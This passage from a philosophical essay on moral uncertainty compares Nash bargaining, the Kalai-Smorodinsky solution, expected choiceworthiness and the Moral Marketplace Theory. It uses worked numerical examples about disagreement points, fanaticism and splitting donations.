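where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1. In effect, each theory first receives its disagreement value, and the theories divide whatever is left in proportion to credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show the different cases in diagrams without numbers. The figures below are new calculations from the formula.

| Credence in Theory 1 | Disagreement point | Probability of A |
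|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0) | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 0.1 | (0, 0) | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0) | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | (0, 0) | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | (0, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | (−49, 0) | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | (−99, 0) | 0 |

At equal credences, moving the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0) raises the first theory's share from 0.5 to 0.7, the same effect as evidence that raises the agent's credence in that theory from 0.5 to 0.7. At a credence of 0.1, the same move raises the theory's share from 0.1 to 0.46. In general, each unit added to d₁ adds 1 − p to the probability of A, so the same increase raises a theory's share more when the agent has less credence in it.

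With three options, the disagreement point can also determine whether the theories compromise. The rows below use the earlier options A (1, 0), B (0.7, 0.7) and C (0, 1), with a credence of 0.8 in Theory 1. The first row repeats the earlier result, and the others are new calculations.

| Disagreement point | Nash choice | Worth of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia, (0, 0) | A with probability 0.33, otherwise B | (0.80, 0.47) |
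| Random dictator, (0.8, 0.2) | A with probability 0.64, otherwise B | (0.89, 0.25) |
| A default worth (0, 0.6) | B | (0.70, 0.70) |
| A default worth (−1.4, −1.4) | A | (1, 0) |

The credences and the options are the same in every row. The random dictator point favors Theory 1 more than the anti-utopia point does because it counts credence twice. Theory 1's higher credence gives it a better starting position and then the larger share of the further gains.

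### Fanaticism through the disagreement point

The Nash rule seems well protected against fanaticism, because scaling up a theory's numbers does not change the result. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is almost certain that she should give her money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which will save a child's life. She also has a very small credence in a religion according to which a rival charity, the Against Hell Foundation, saves souls from eternal damnation, and a soul is worth astronomically more than a life. Under MEC, the Against Hell Foundation may well get the money. Suppose her credence in the religion is 0.1%. If she bargains over the two charities from the anti-utopia point, the Against Hell Foundation gets a one in a thousand chance of receiving the money, however much a soul is worth.

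But this protection assumes that the disagreement point is rescaled along with everything else. Moving the point alone can have a drastic effect, as in the last row of the first table above, where the agent is 99% sure of Theory 1 but chooses B, Theory 2's favorite, with certainty. On Theory 1, B is only one unit worse than A, while a breakdown would be 99 units worse than B. On Theory 2, a breakdown would be no worse than A.

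Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the general condition under which Theory 2 gets its way completely:

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − d₁)] × [(u₂(B) − d₂) / (u₂(B) − u₂(A))]

The first fraction on the right is small when a breakdown would be terrible according to Theory 1. The second is close to 1 when A would be about as bad as a breakdown according to Theory 2. In the example, the left side is 0.01/0.99 and the right side is 1/99 × 1. These are equal, so the case lies exactly on the boundary, where the Nash rule already selects B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say this outcome is unsurprising because Theory 1 has a very weak bargaining position, but that this won't reassure anyone who objects to fanaticism. They think it is unclear whether real cases such as Heiyau's insects meet the condition.

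Such a point could arise if the agent had another option worth (−99, 0), a catastrophe on Theory 1 and no worse than A on Theory 2. Neither theory recommends this option. But if the agent uses the anti-utopia point of all its options, adding this one moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−99, 0), and the theory with 1% credence determines the choice. If the agent uses only the options on the Pareto frontier, it excludes this one, since A is better on one theory and equal on the other. The agent then chooses A with probability 0.99 again.

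An improbable theory can also gain influence because the disagreement point gives it too high a payoff. If the point is (0, 0.9), a theory with 1% credence gets its favorite option nine times in ten, because every lottery that gives it less than 0.9 is ineligible.

Using "do nothing" as the default produces an extreme version of this. Sophie again has the murderer at her door and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. If silence is the disagreement point, it is already the best outcome under the ban, and any lottery that includes a lie is worse. Sophie must therefore keep silent, even if her credence in the ban is one in a billion. Any theory that ranks inaction strictly first rules out every other option in the same way. If the disagreement point is instead the anti-utopia point of her two options, she lies with probability 0.99.

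### Very distant disagreement points

The point may also lie far below all the available options on every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not discuss this case, but the result follows from their formula. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising

p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + …

Put each theory's zero somewhere among the available options, so that |dᵢ| is the distance down to the disagreement point. A logarithm curves sharply near zero but is almost straight far from it. When |dᵢ| is very large compared with the differences between the options, log(uᵢ − dᵢ) is close to log|dᵢ| + uᵢ/|dᵢ|. The first part is the same for every option, so the agent in effect maximises

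(p₁/|d₁|)u₁ + (p₂/|d₂|)u₂ + …

This is MEC with each credence divided by the distance to the disagreement point, and the special tendency to compromise disappears. In the three-option example, a point at (−1.4, −1.4) was already low enough for the agent to choose A outright, as it would under MEC.

The disagreement point also reintroduces an exchange rate between theories, which bargaining was meant to make unnecessary. Suppose the agent has equal credence in both theories and the disagreement point is (−100, −1,000). A unit on Theory 1 then counts ten times as much as a unit on Theory 2. The agent chooses A, worth (1, 0), over the compromise worth (0.7, 0.7), because a breakdown would be so much worse on Theory 2. The enormous possible loss gives Theory 2 too little influence over ordinary choices, whereas under MEC enormous stakes can give a theory too much.

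The choice of disagreement point matters most for an agent that could cause very bad outcomes. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome the agent could cause, it is not much worse than the alternative for someone who can only choose between two charities. For an AI system with access to laboratories or power grids, it might be a catastrophe. Giving the system more power to do harm would then change how it makes harmless decisions, even if it never considered using that power.

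Suppose Sophie sets each theory's disagreement point at the worst result of any act that anyone could perform, instead of the worse of the results of her own two options. Measured from ten billion people in agony, saving a family of four increases the utilitarian gain by less than a billionth, while a single lie reduces the ban's gain to zero. Sophie therefore lies only if her credence in the ban is below about four in ten billion. Equal ranges over all possible options looked fanatical under MEC because they gave the same verdict. The Nash rule gives it for a similar reason, since both rules measure how much a choice matters to a theory against the worst possible outcome by that theory's standards.

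### The grant-maker's fourth application

Abdullah, the grant-maker, faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Under the all-species and humans-only theories, his applications are worth (10, 10) for cash transfers, (20, 0) for leaflets, (15, 9) for eradication and (−50, 0) for the migraine research. Including the migraine research made MEC with equal ranges switch from eradication to cash transfers. It can also affect the Nash rule by moving the disagreement point, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not work out the numbers.

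With three applications and equal credences, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0). The exponents are equal, so we can ignore them. The gains are (0, 10) for cash transfers, (10, 0) for leaflets and (5, 9) for eradication, so the products are 0, 0 and 45. No lottery gives a product above 45, so Abdullah funds eradication.

The fourth application moves the anti-utopia point of all the options to (−50, 0). The gains become (60, 10), (70, 0) and (65, 9), and their products are 600, 0 and 585. Abdullah now funds cash transfers, and again no lottery improves on this. On the all-species theory, choosing eradication over cash transfers used to raise the gain from 0 to 5. Now it raises the gain from 60 to 65, and this increase of about 8% doesn't make up for the 10% loss on the humans-only theory.

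The switch depends on exactly how bad the rat experiments are. If they are worth −30 or better on the all-species theory, Abdullah still funds eradication. If they are worth −40 or worse, he funds cash transfers, and between those values he holds a lottery. So he would have to estimate carefully the harm of a project he doesn't intend to fund.

The switch does not occur with the other candidate disagreement points, though they do not all lead to the same grant. In the table, making no grant is assumed to be worth 0 on both theories.

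| Disagreement point | Choice from three applications | Choice from four applications |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia of all options | Eradication | Cash transfers |
| Anti-utopia of the Pareto frontier | Eradication | Eradication |
| Random dictator, (15, 5) | Eradication with probability 7/9, otherwise leaflets | The same lottery |
| No grant, (0, 0) | Eradication | Eradication |

The leaflets have some chance of being chosen under the random dictator point because the all-species theory already gets 15 there, exactly what eradication is worth to it. It therefore gains from an agreement only if the agreement gives the leaflets some probability.

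Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not insist on full independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they find a weaker condition compelling, namely that adding an option should make no difference if it leaves the Pareto frontier unchanged. Nash bargaining satisfies this condition when the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point of the frontier, and MEC satisfies it when spread is measured along the frontier, so they conclude that the two approaches are roughly on a par here.

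The repair only removes the influence of options that are off the Pareto frontier. Suppose a fifth applicant proposes medical research that is very cruel to animals but helps people slightly more than cash transfers do, worth (−50, 10.1). It is the best option on the humans-only theory, so it is on the frontier. The frontier's anti-utopia point is now (−50, 0), and Abdullah switches to cash transfers after all. Frontier-based MEC with equal ranges also switches, by about 11.4 to 11.2. An agent that recalculates the disagreement point from its options therefore loses the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Nash's formula guarantees when the disagreement point is fixed.

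Fanaticism can return in the same way. Suppose the agent with 99% credence in Theory 1, choosing between A (1, 0) and B (0, 1), gains a third option worth (−99, 1.001). This option is barely better than B on Theory 2 but catastrophic on Theory 1. It lowers the anti-utopia point to (−99, 0), so the agent chooses B for certain. The new option strengthens Theory 2's bargaining position as a threat would, although nobody has made one. Removing dominated options would not help, because the new option is on the frontier. An AI system with a little credence in a view on which human extinction would be best could face a choice with this structure.

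### Splitting a budget

The logarithm in the Nash formula is also why the rule favors compromise. The logarithm flattens as gains grow, so an extra unit of gain counts for more when a theory has gained little than when it has gained a lot. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this as a kind of risk aversion about which moral theory is true.

They illustrate it with two acts and an unknown fact that is equally likely to be true or false. Act a is worth (2, 1) if the fact is true and (1, 2) if it is false. Act b is worth (2, 1) either way. With equal credences and a common scale, the acts tie under MEC, because both have an expected worth of 1.5. But a is worth 1.5 in expectation on each theory, while b is worth 2 on one and 1 on the other. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the weighted Nash products are 1.5 for a and about 1.41 for b, so the agent chooses a.

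The Nash rule with the anti-utopia point seems to suit donors such as James, who has a fixed budget to divide between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. He has some credence in a theory on which fighting poverty does far more good per dollar, and some in a theory on which improving animal welfare does. If the good done on each theory is proportional to the money spent, then under MEC James should give everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that many people in his position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money. The Nash rule supports a split. If James has 60% credence in the theory that favors fighting poverty, he can give that cause 60% of the budget.

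However, he could equally well toss a weighted coin and give the whole budget to one cause, with a 60% chance that it goes to fighting poverty. This gamble has the same expected value as the split on each theory, and the Nash rule depends only on expected values within each theory. The rule is risk-averse between theories but not about the outcome of the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. They infer that the Nash rule does not capture what these donors care about. Either the good done is not proportional to the money spent, in which case MEC may recommend splitting too, or splitting is no better than backing one cause.

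One could defend the coin toss by arguing that if thousands of donors each toss a weighted coin, their total donations will be split between the causes in about the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this mixes up two problems. They would first work out what one agent should do under moral uncertainty, and only then ask which procedure has good results when many people follow it.

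Another possible reply is that the tie disappears if the causes have diminishing returns. Suppose that, according to the theory that favors it, each cause does good equal to the square root of its share of the budget. A 60–40 split is then worth about 0.77 on the first theory and 0.63 on the second, while the coin toss is worth only 0.6 and 0.4. The Nash rule now ranks the split strictly higher, and still divides the money 60–40. If the theories' values are on a common scale, MEC would also split the money, at about 69–31. Most causes probably have diminishing returns at some level of spending, so the objection is less pressing in practice. But it still stands, because the Nash rule gives no weight to splitting as such.

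The shares also stop matching the credences when only one cause has diminishing returns. If the value of fighting poverty grows with the square root of spending, but the value of animal welfare work stays proportional to spending, the Nash rule gives poverty about 43% of the budget, although James has 60% credence in the theory that favors it. An agent that wants its spending to match its credences therefore cannot rely on the anti-utopia point.

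### A change of verdict

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of MEC, which normalises the theories' scales by their spread. Their reasons were the indifference between splitting and tossing a coin, and the way the verdict changes when the agent groups its decisions differently. They thought the most plausible way to resist this conclusion was to point out that the Nash rule is somewhat less prone to fanaticism. How well that response succeeds depends on the choice of disagreement point.

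Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2024 article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* is more favorable to bargaining and leaves open which of the two approaches is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who defend their own bargaining theory, cite both this later verdict and the objections. They argue that some of the objections don't apply if a different disagreement point is used.

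## The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as an alternative

The Nash rule counts each theory's gain over the disagreement point but ignores how much the theory could have gained at best. The rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 uses both. We first find each party's ideal value, which is the most it could get from any outcome that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. Every party then receives the same fraction of the distance from its disagreement value to its ideal value, and that fraction is as large as the options allow. With two parties and ideal values b₁ and b₂, the settlement is the best available point at which

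(u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂)

On a graph, this is where a straight line from the disagreement point towards (b₁, b₂) leaves the set of available outcomes.

Garrido-Merchán compares the two rules using a pie divided between two people. One values a share x at x, while the other is risk-averse and values the remainder at √(1 − x). Both get nothing without an agreement, and each values the whole pie at 1. The Nash rule maximises x√(1 − x), which peaks where 2(1 − x) = x. The first person therefore gets two thirds of the pie, and the values are (0.667, 0.577). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets x = √(1 − x), so x² + x − 1 = 0 and x = 0.618, which gives values of (0.618, 0.618). The risk-averse person gets 38% of the pie under this rule, compared with 33% under the Nash rule.

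The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, like Nash's, does not depend on the scale of each person's utility, so Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in saying that it does. If we multiply the second person's values by 10, their ideal value also becomes 10 and x is still 0.618. Garrido-Merchán's description fits the egalitarian rule, which, as Kalai and Kalai (2011) note, Ehud Kalai considered in 1977. That rule maximises the smallest gain without dividing by the ideal values. It also gives 0.618 on the original pie, but after the multiplication it gives the first person 99% of the pie. An agent could use the egalitarian rule only with intertheoretic comparisons, which the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not need.

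### Monotonicity in place of independence

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other conditions and replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Suppose the set of options changes so that, whatever party 1 gets, party 2 can get at least as much as before, while party 1's ideal value stays the same. Monotonicity requires that party 2 not end up with less. For two parties, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule meets all four conditions.

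The Nash rule violates monotonicity. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, show a case in which a larger set of options lowers one party's Nash payoff from 0.7 to 0.65. The same can happen with the earlier options A (1, 0), B (0.7, 0.7) and C (0, 1). With equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both choose B. Adding an option D, worth (1, 0.65), leaves the best available payoff to Theory 2 at least as high as before for any given payoff to Theory 1. But the Nash rule switches to D, whose product is 0.65 against 0.49 for B, and Theory 2's payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.65. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the agent chooses a lottery with a 74% chance of D and a 26% chance of C, which is worth 0.74 on both theories.

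This is a serious complaint against Nash when the bargainers are people, because someone who loses from having better options has a reason to destroy them. *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* (Driesen, 2012) describes monotonicity as a guarantee that nobody gains by destroying their own utility. Moral theories can't destroy anything, so this reason doesn't apply to them. The Nash choice also looks better from the agent's side. D is perfect on Theory 1 and fairly good on Theory 2. To raise the expected score on Theory 2 from 0.65 to 0.74, the Kalai-Smorodinsky agent accepts a 26% chance of an option that is worthless on Theory 1. Someone who wanted to treat the theories as equals might accept that, but someone who only wanted to hedge against being wrong would probably choose D.

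### When a theory's best option disappears

Without independence, an option can affect the settlement even if nobody would choose it. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the disagreement point at (0, 0), both rules select (0.5, 0.5). If we remove every outcome that gives the second party more than 0.5, the Nash settlement stays the same. But the second party's ideal value falls to 0.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky line now runs towards (1, 0.5) and the settlement moves to (2/3, 1/3), where that line leaves the set.

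Suppose James, the donor with a budget to divide, has equal credence in a theory that values only fighting poverty and one that values only animal welfare. Each dollar does the same amount of good according to the theory that favors it, and the disagreement point is spending nothing. Both rules split the money evenly. The animal charity then tells him that it can't use more than half of his budget. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now reduces the charity's share from a half to a third, even though it was never going to get more than half.

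Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, defends this kind of shift with an argument from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory. They argue that people bargain with their best possible outcome in mind, so a party will settle for less when that outcome gets worse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the argument has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. This seems generous, because the charity's limit gives James no evidence about whether animal welfare matters, and a theory has no expectations that could fall.

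### Credence as a weight

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule among the alternatives to Nash's but don't pursue it. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) also look for a replacement for MEC, but without bargaining. They define fanaticism as a mathematical property of rules for combining welfare, and propose choosing the option with the highest median score or the highest trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme scores. The results below are therefore new calculations.

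The original rule gives a theory with 1% credence the same fraction of its possible gain as one with 99%. William Thomson's weighted version, which Driesen describes, makes the fractions proportional to a set of weights, and credences are the natural choice. The weighted rule sometimes selects a point where one theory could still gain without the other losing anything. Juan Dubra's amendment for two parties gives that theory the remaining gain.

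If A (1, 0) and C (0, 1) are the only options and the anti-utopia point is the disagreement point, an agent with credence p in Theory 1 who uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution chooses A with probability p, as under the Nash rule. The two rules differ once B (0.7, 0.7) is also available.

| Credence in Theory 1 | Nash choice | Worth | Weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky choice | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
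| 0.5 | B | (0.70, 0.70) | B | (0.70, 0.70) |
| 0.6 | B | (0.70, 0.70) | A with probability 0.26, otherwise B | (0.78, 0.52) |
| 0.8 | A with probability 0.33, otherwise B | (0.80, 0.47) | A with probability 0.68, otherwise B | (0.90, 0.23) |
| 0.99 | A with probability 0.97, otherwise B | (0.99, 0.02) | A with probability 0.99, otherwise B | (1.00, 0.01) |

The weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky rule chooses B outright only when the credences are exactly equal, not over the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7. At a credence of 0.6 in Theory 1, its choice is 0.08 better than B on Theory 1 but 0.18 worse on Theory 2. The rule requires the fractions to be in the ratio 60 to 40, even when a more equal outcome is nearly as good for the favored theory.

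The weights also bring back the problem of counting theories. Sophie again has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. If killing and refusing are her only options, she kills with probability 0.6. Suppose she then divides her utilitarianism into two doctrines with 30% each, which agree about this case. If she kills with probability x, both doctrines receive the fraction x and the opposing theory receives 1 − x. The weights require a ratio of 30 to 40 between these fractions, so x falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. If she divided her utilitarianism into six doctrines with 10% each, x would fall to 0.2.

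Choosing different weights doesn't solve this problem, which the Nash rule doesn't have. Suppose each theory's fraction is proportional to some function w of its credence. For Sophie's discovery to make no difference, w(0.3) would have to equal w(0.6), and other ways of dividing a theory require the same equality for every other pair of credences. So w would have to be constant, and credence would have no effect. Sophie could merge theories that agree about everything before she bargains, but two theories that differ only in some remote case would still count separately.

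### Three theories and no agreement

With three or more parties, the rule can fail even when all the weights are equal. Consider a donor with equal credence in three theories. Theory 1 values only gifts to fight poverty, Theory 2 values only gifts to animals, and Theory 3 values all gifts equally. Giving everything to fight poverty is worth (1, 0, 1), giving everything to animals is worth (0, 1, 1), and keeping the money is worth (0, 0, 0), which is the disagreement point. She can mix these options in any proportions.

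If she gives a fraction *a* of her money to fight poverty and a fraction *b* to animals, the outcome is worth *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* on the three theories. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires these values to be equal, which happens only when *a* and *b* are both zero. She therefore keeps all her money, which is the worst available outcome on every theory. Under the Nash rule, she splits the money evenly, for values of (0.5, 0.5, 1).

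Some versions of the rule assume that a party can always throw value away. The settlement would then be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which still wastes half of what Theory 3 could have had and corresponds to no action available to the donor. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives a milder example without that assumption, in which the rule selects (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) although (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) is available.

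Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, proved that for groups of more than two, no efficient rule can have all the other properties that single out the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule for groups of two. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, proposed a modified rule that makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This rule satisfies a restricted form of monotonicity, and a restricted form of independence that applies only when the ideal values don't change.

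Driesen (2012) explains how to find this settlement. The procedure raises all the fractions together from zero until some party's fraction can rise no further without another party losing. It fixes that party's fraction and continues with the others until none can rise. During the search, a party may have less than the final outcome gives it. In the donor's case, all three fractions rise to 0.5, where Theories 1 and 2 stop because they compete for the same money. Theory 3 continues to 1, and the result is the same even split as in the Nash solution.

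Driesen's weighted version raises the fractions at different speeds. If the donor's credences are 50%, 30% and 20%, she gives 62.5% of the money to fight poverty and 37.5% to animals, again as under the Nash rule. The procedure makes the outcome efficient, but it doesn't solve the problem of splitting theories. Sophie's probability of killing still falls to 0.43, because at that point neither side can gain without the other losing.

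### Lopsided disagreement points

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule measures gains from a disagreement point too, so a badly placed point distorts it. Take two options, A (1, 0) and B (0, 1), with equal credences and a disagreement point of (−99, 0). The ideal values are both 1. If the agent chooses A with probability x, the condition is

(x + 99)/100 = 1 − x

which gives x = 1/101. Theory 1 gets about 0.01. Both theories have received 99% of their possible gain, but Theory 1 had 99% of its gain merely from avoiding a breakdown.

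The distortion is often smaller than under the Nash rule. The next table uses credences as weights.

| Credence in Theory 1 | Disagreement point | Probability of A, Nash | Probability of A, weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | (−99, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | (−99, 0) | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | (0, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the disagreement point is (−99, 0), the Nash rule lets a theory with 1% credence decide the matter, but the weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not. If the fractions of their possible gains that the two theories get are in the ratio 99 to 1, the less credible theory gets at most 1/99 of its possible gain, because the other can't get more than all of its own. This protects against one kind of fanaticism, but it doesn't help when the disagreement point gives the improbable theory too much, as in the last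 row.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also depends on how the agent counts theories. If the agent divides its 99% credence in Theory 1 among 99 versions that agree about A and B, each version is only as credible as Theory 2. All the fractions must then be equal, and the probability of A falls from 0.99 to 0.5.

A different problem appears when a breakdown would be terrible on both theories. Suppose the disagreement point is (−99, −99), B (0.7, 0.7) and C (0, 1) are available alongside A, and the agent has 51% credence in Theory 1. Even A gives Theory 2 99% of its possible gain. The weights require a larger gap than that between the theories' shares of their possible gains, so Theory 1 reaches its ideal value first and the agent chooses A outright. At 49% credence it chooses C outright. It compromises only if its credences are within about a quarter of a percentage point of equal, so it almost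 always follows the more credible theory. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe, and that used the worst it could do as its disagreement point, would therefore lose nearly all the benefit of bargaining.

Kapeller and Steinerberger offer some evidence that the unweighted rule is less sensitive to small errors in the disagreement point. They imagine a divorcing couple who go to court over a vase before dividing everything else, and model the ruling as a small shift of the disagreement point in a random direction. In their example, shifts of 0.1 lower the first party's payoff by an average of about 0.035 under the Nash rule and about 0.001 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. But they chose a disagreement point at which the Nash settlement is at a corner of the set and the slightest shift in some directions moves it off, so some shifts lower the first party's payoff and none can raise it.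 The comparison would be less favorable to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule at other disagreement points.

### Equalising where MEC adds

Range-normalised MEC uses nearly the same scale as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. If the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point and the ideal values are the best available, both rules score an option by how far it lies along the range from each theory's worst option to its best. MEC adds these scores, weighted by credence, while the Nash rule multiplies them and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule equalises them.

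For Abdullah, the grant-maker, eradicating the disease scores 0.5 on the all-species theory and 0.9 on the humans-only theory. Leaflets score 1 and 0 respectively, and cash transfers score 0 and 1. With equal credences, MEC and the Nash rule both select eradication. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Abdullah holds a lottery with a 5/7 chance of eradication and a 2/7 chance of leaflets, with an expected score of 0.64 on both theories. He gives up 0.26 on the humans-only theory to gain 0.14 on the other. If the theories are only two guesses about what matters, it is unclear why he should accept that loss to make their scores equal.

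The fourth application, for the harmful migraine research, doesn't change this lottery if the disagreement point stays fixed, because a dominated option can't raise anyone's ideal value. If the application lowers the anti-utopia point, Abdullah moves to a 5/6 chance of eradication and a 1/6 chance of cash transfers. Under the same conditions, the Nash rule and MEC both switch entirely to cash transfers, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's choice changes the least of the three here.

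However, MEC has the formal advantage of treating lotteries as expected utility theory requires. Under either bargaining rule, an agent with equal credences is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), yet strictly prefers a coin toss between them to either one. Expected utility theory rules this out, since a gamble between two equally good options should be exactly as good as each of them. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves more generally that no aggregation rule meeting its rationality condition is consistent with either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Defenders of bargaining can reply that the coin toss is fairer to the theories, but they then need to explain why fairness to theories should matter.

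### Choosing one design among many

The rule has a use in engineering, where the parties are objectives such as cost and speed. Bayesian optimisation searches for good designs when each test takes a lot of time or money, using a statistical model to decide what to test next. With many objectives, the Pareto frontier can contain far more designs than anyone could test or compare. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) and its follow-up, *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021), use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to choose a single compromise.

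Designs often have gaps between them, and an engineer can't fill a gap by randomizing between two designs. The line towards the ideal point may therefore miss every design, so both papers use an extension by Hougaard and Tvede. It selects the efficient design whose smallest fraction of the maximum possible gain is largest. Among A (1, 0), B (0.7, 0.7) and C (0, 1), it selects B.

The difficulty with credence does not arise in this setting, because engineers who weight all objectives equally can measure the same thing twice without changing the result. Garrido-Merchán suggests that the rule could similarly serve as a target for a reinforcement learning system that pursues several rewards. Such a system would have to estimate the most it could get of each reward, and errors in these estimates could shift its target. Suppose two rewards trade off one for one, as in the triangle, and the system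 estimates that it could get 2 on the first when it could really get only 1. It would aim for (2/3, 1/3) instead of (1/2, 1/2), giving the first reward too large a share.

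## Giving each theory its own share of resources to trade

Neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule specifies where the disagreement point should be. One answer comes from markets, where two people who can't agree on a trade each keep what they own and use it as they like. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply this idea to moral theories in their Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. A theory may spend its share alone or make contracts with other theories, and it accepts a contract only if it gains. The disagreement point is therefore the outcome when every theory spends its share alone.

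Two of the three authors had already published versions of the idea. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, described informally how the bargaining might go in a range of cases. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, worked out a more formal version.

### Torn Up and proportional giving

The simplest case is Jane's choice between deworming pills and soup kitchens, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call Torn Up. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% of her fortune to deworming, the gift is worth 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on the first theory and d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d on the second. If the two scales are comparable, its expected choiceworthiness is

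0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This rises with d, so under MEC Jane gives everything to deworming. She would do the same at a credence of 51%, but at 49% she would give everything to soup kitchens.

In the marketplace, the first theory owns 60% of the fortune and the second owns 40%. They have nothing to trade, because moving a dollar from one to the other helps one and hurts the other, so each spends its own share and Jane splits her money 60–40. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this intuitively right. They add that some large donors already give in roughly this way, including the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which divided its funds among several "worldviews".

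The 60–40 split also holds when only one cause has diminishing returns. Under the Nash rule with the anti-utopia point, diminishing returns cut poverty's share of James's budget to 43%. In the marketplace poverty still gets 60%, because any other division would leave one theory worse off than spending its own share. The result depends on Lloyd's assumption that neither theory is risk-seeking. If the good done by each cause grew with the square of its funding, a 60–40 split would be worth 0.36 and 0.16 to the two theories. A weighted lottery for the whole budget would be worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both theories would agree to the lottery.

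Giving each theory its own resources limits fanaticism, since a religion with 0.1% credence controls only 0.1% of the money. It should also limit how much demanding theories can require. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for a car. He mostly believes a common-sense morality on which giving the money to charity is good but optional, and has a little credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give it. MEC favors giving everything, because giving is permissible on both theories. Under the marketplace approach, George may give either everything or only the share that Singer's view owns.

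This conflicts with another part of their theory, which requires the outcome to lie on the Pareto frontier. If common-sense morality ranks the options equally, giving everything is better on Singer's view and no worse on the other, so George has to give everything after all. They could avoid this by including George's own interests in the common-sense theory. The car would then rank higher on that theory, and he would give only the share allotted to Singer's view.

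### Procreation

Spending separately can be wasteful. In Procreation, Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which she should fund a fertility program, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong and she should fund contraception. Both theories also see some good in malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the theories value her gift at

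u₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

u₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

If each theory spends its half on its favorite program, the effects cancel and the outcome is worth 0 on both theories. Both can do better by agreeing to fund nets. Because the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash rule maximises u₁ × u₂, which equals (3m)² − (10f − 10c)². This product is largest when all the money goes to nets, which is worth 3 on each theory.

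Under the Nash rule, rescaling one theory's values never changes the choice. (The paper illustrates this by multiplying the second theory's values by ten, but one expression has 30m where it should have 3m.) On the scales as written, MEC also chooses nets, because the disputed terms cancel when Jane averages the theories' values. The case therefore shows why theories that own shares need to trade, but it gives no reason to prefer the marketplace to MEC.

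Plant describes a similar conflict and suggests that very unequal shares could prevent a deal. If one side has £1,000 and the other has £1, the richer side may put up with slight opposition rather than commit all its money to a compromise. But it could commit just £1 to match the other side. Both would gain, as the new calculations for Procreation below illustrate.

| Credence in total utilitarianism | Without a deal | With a deal |
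|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% fertility, 50% contraception | 100% nets |
| 0.6 | 60% fertility, 40% contraception | 12% fertility, 88% nets |
| 0.9 | 90% fertility, 10% contraception | 78% fertility, 22% nets |

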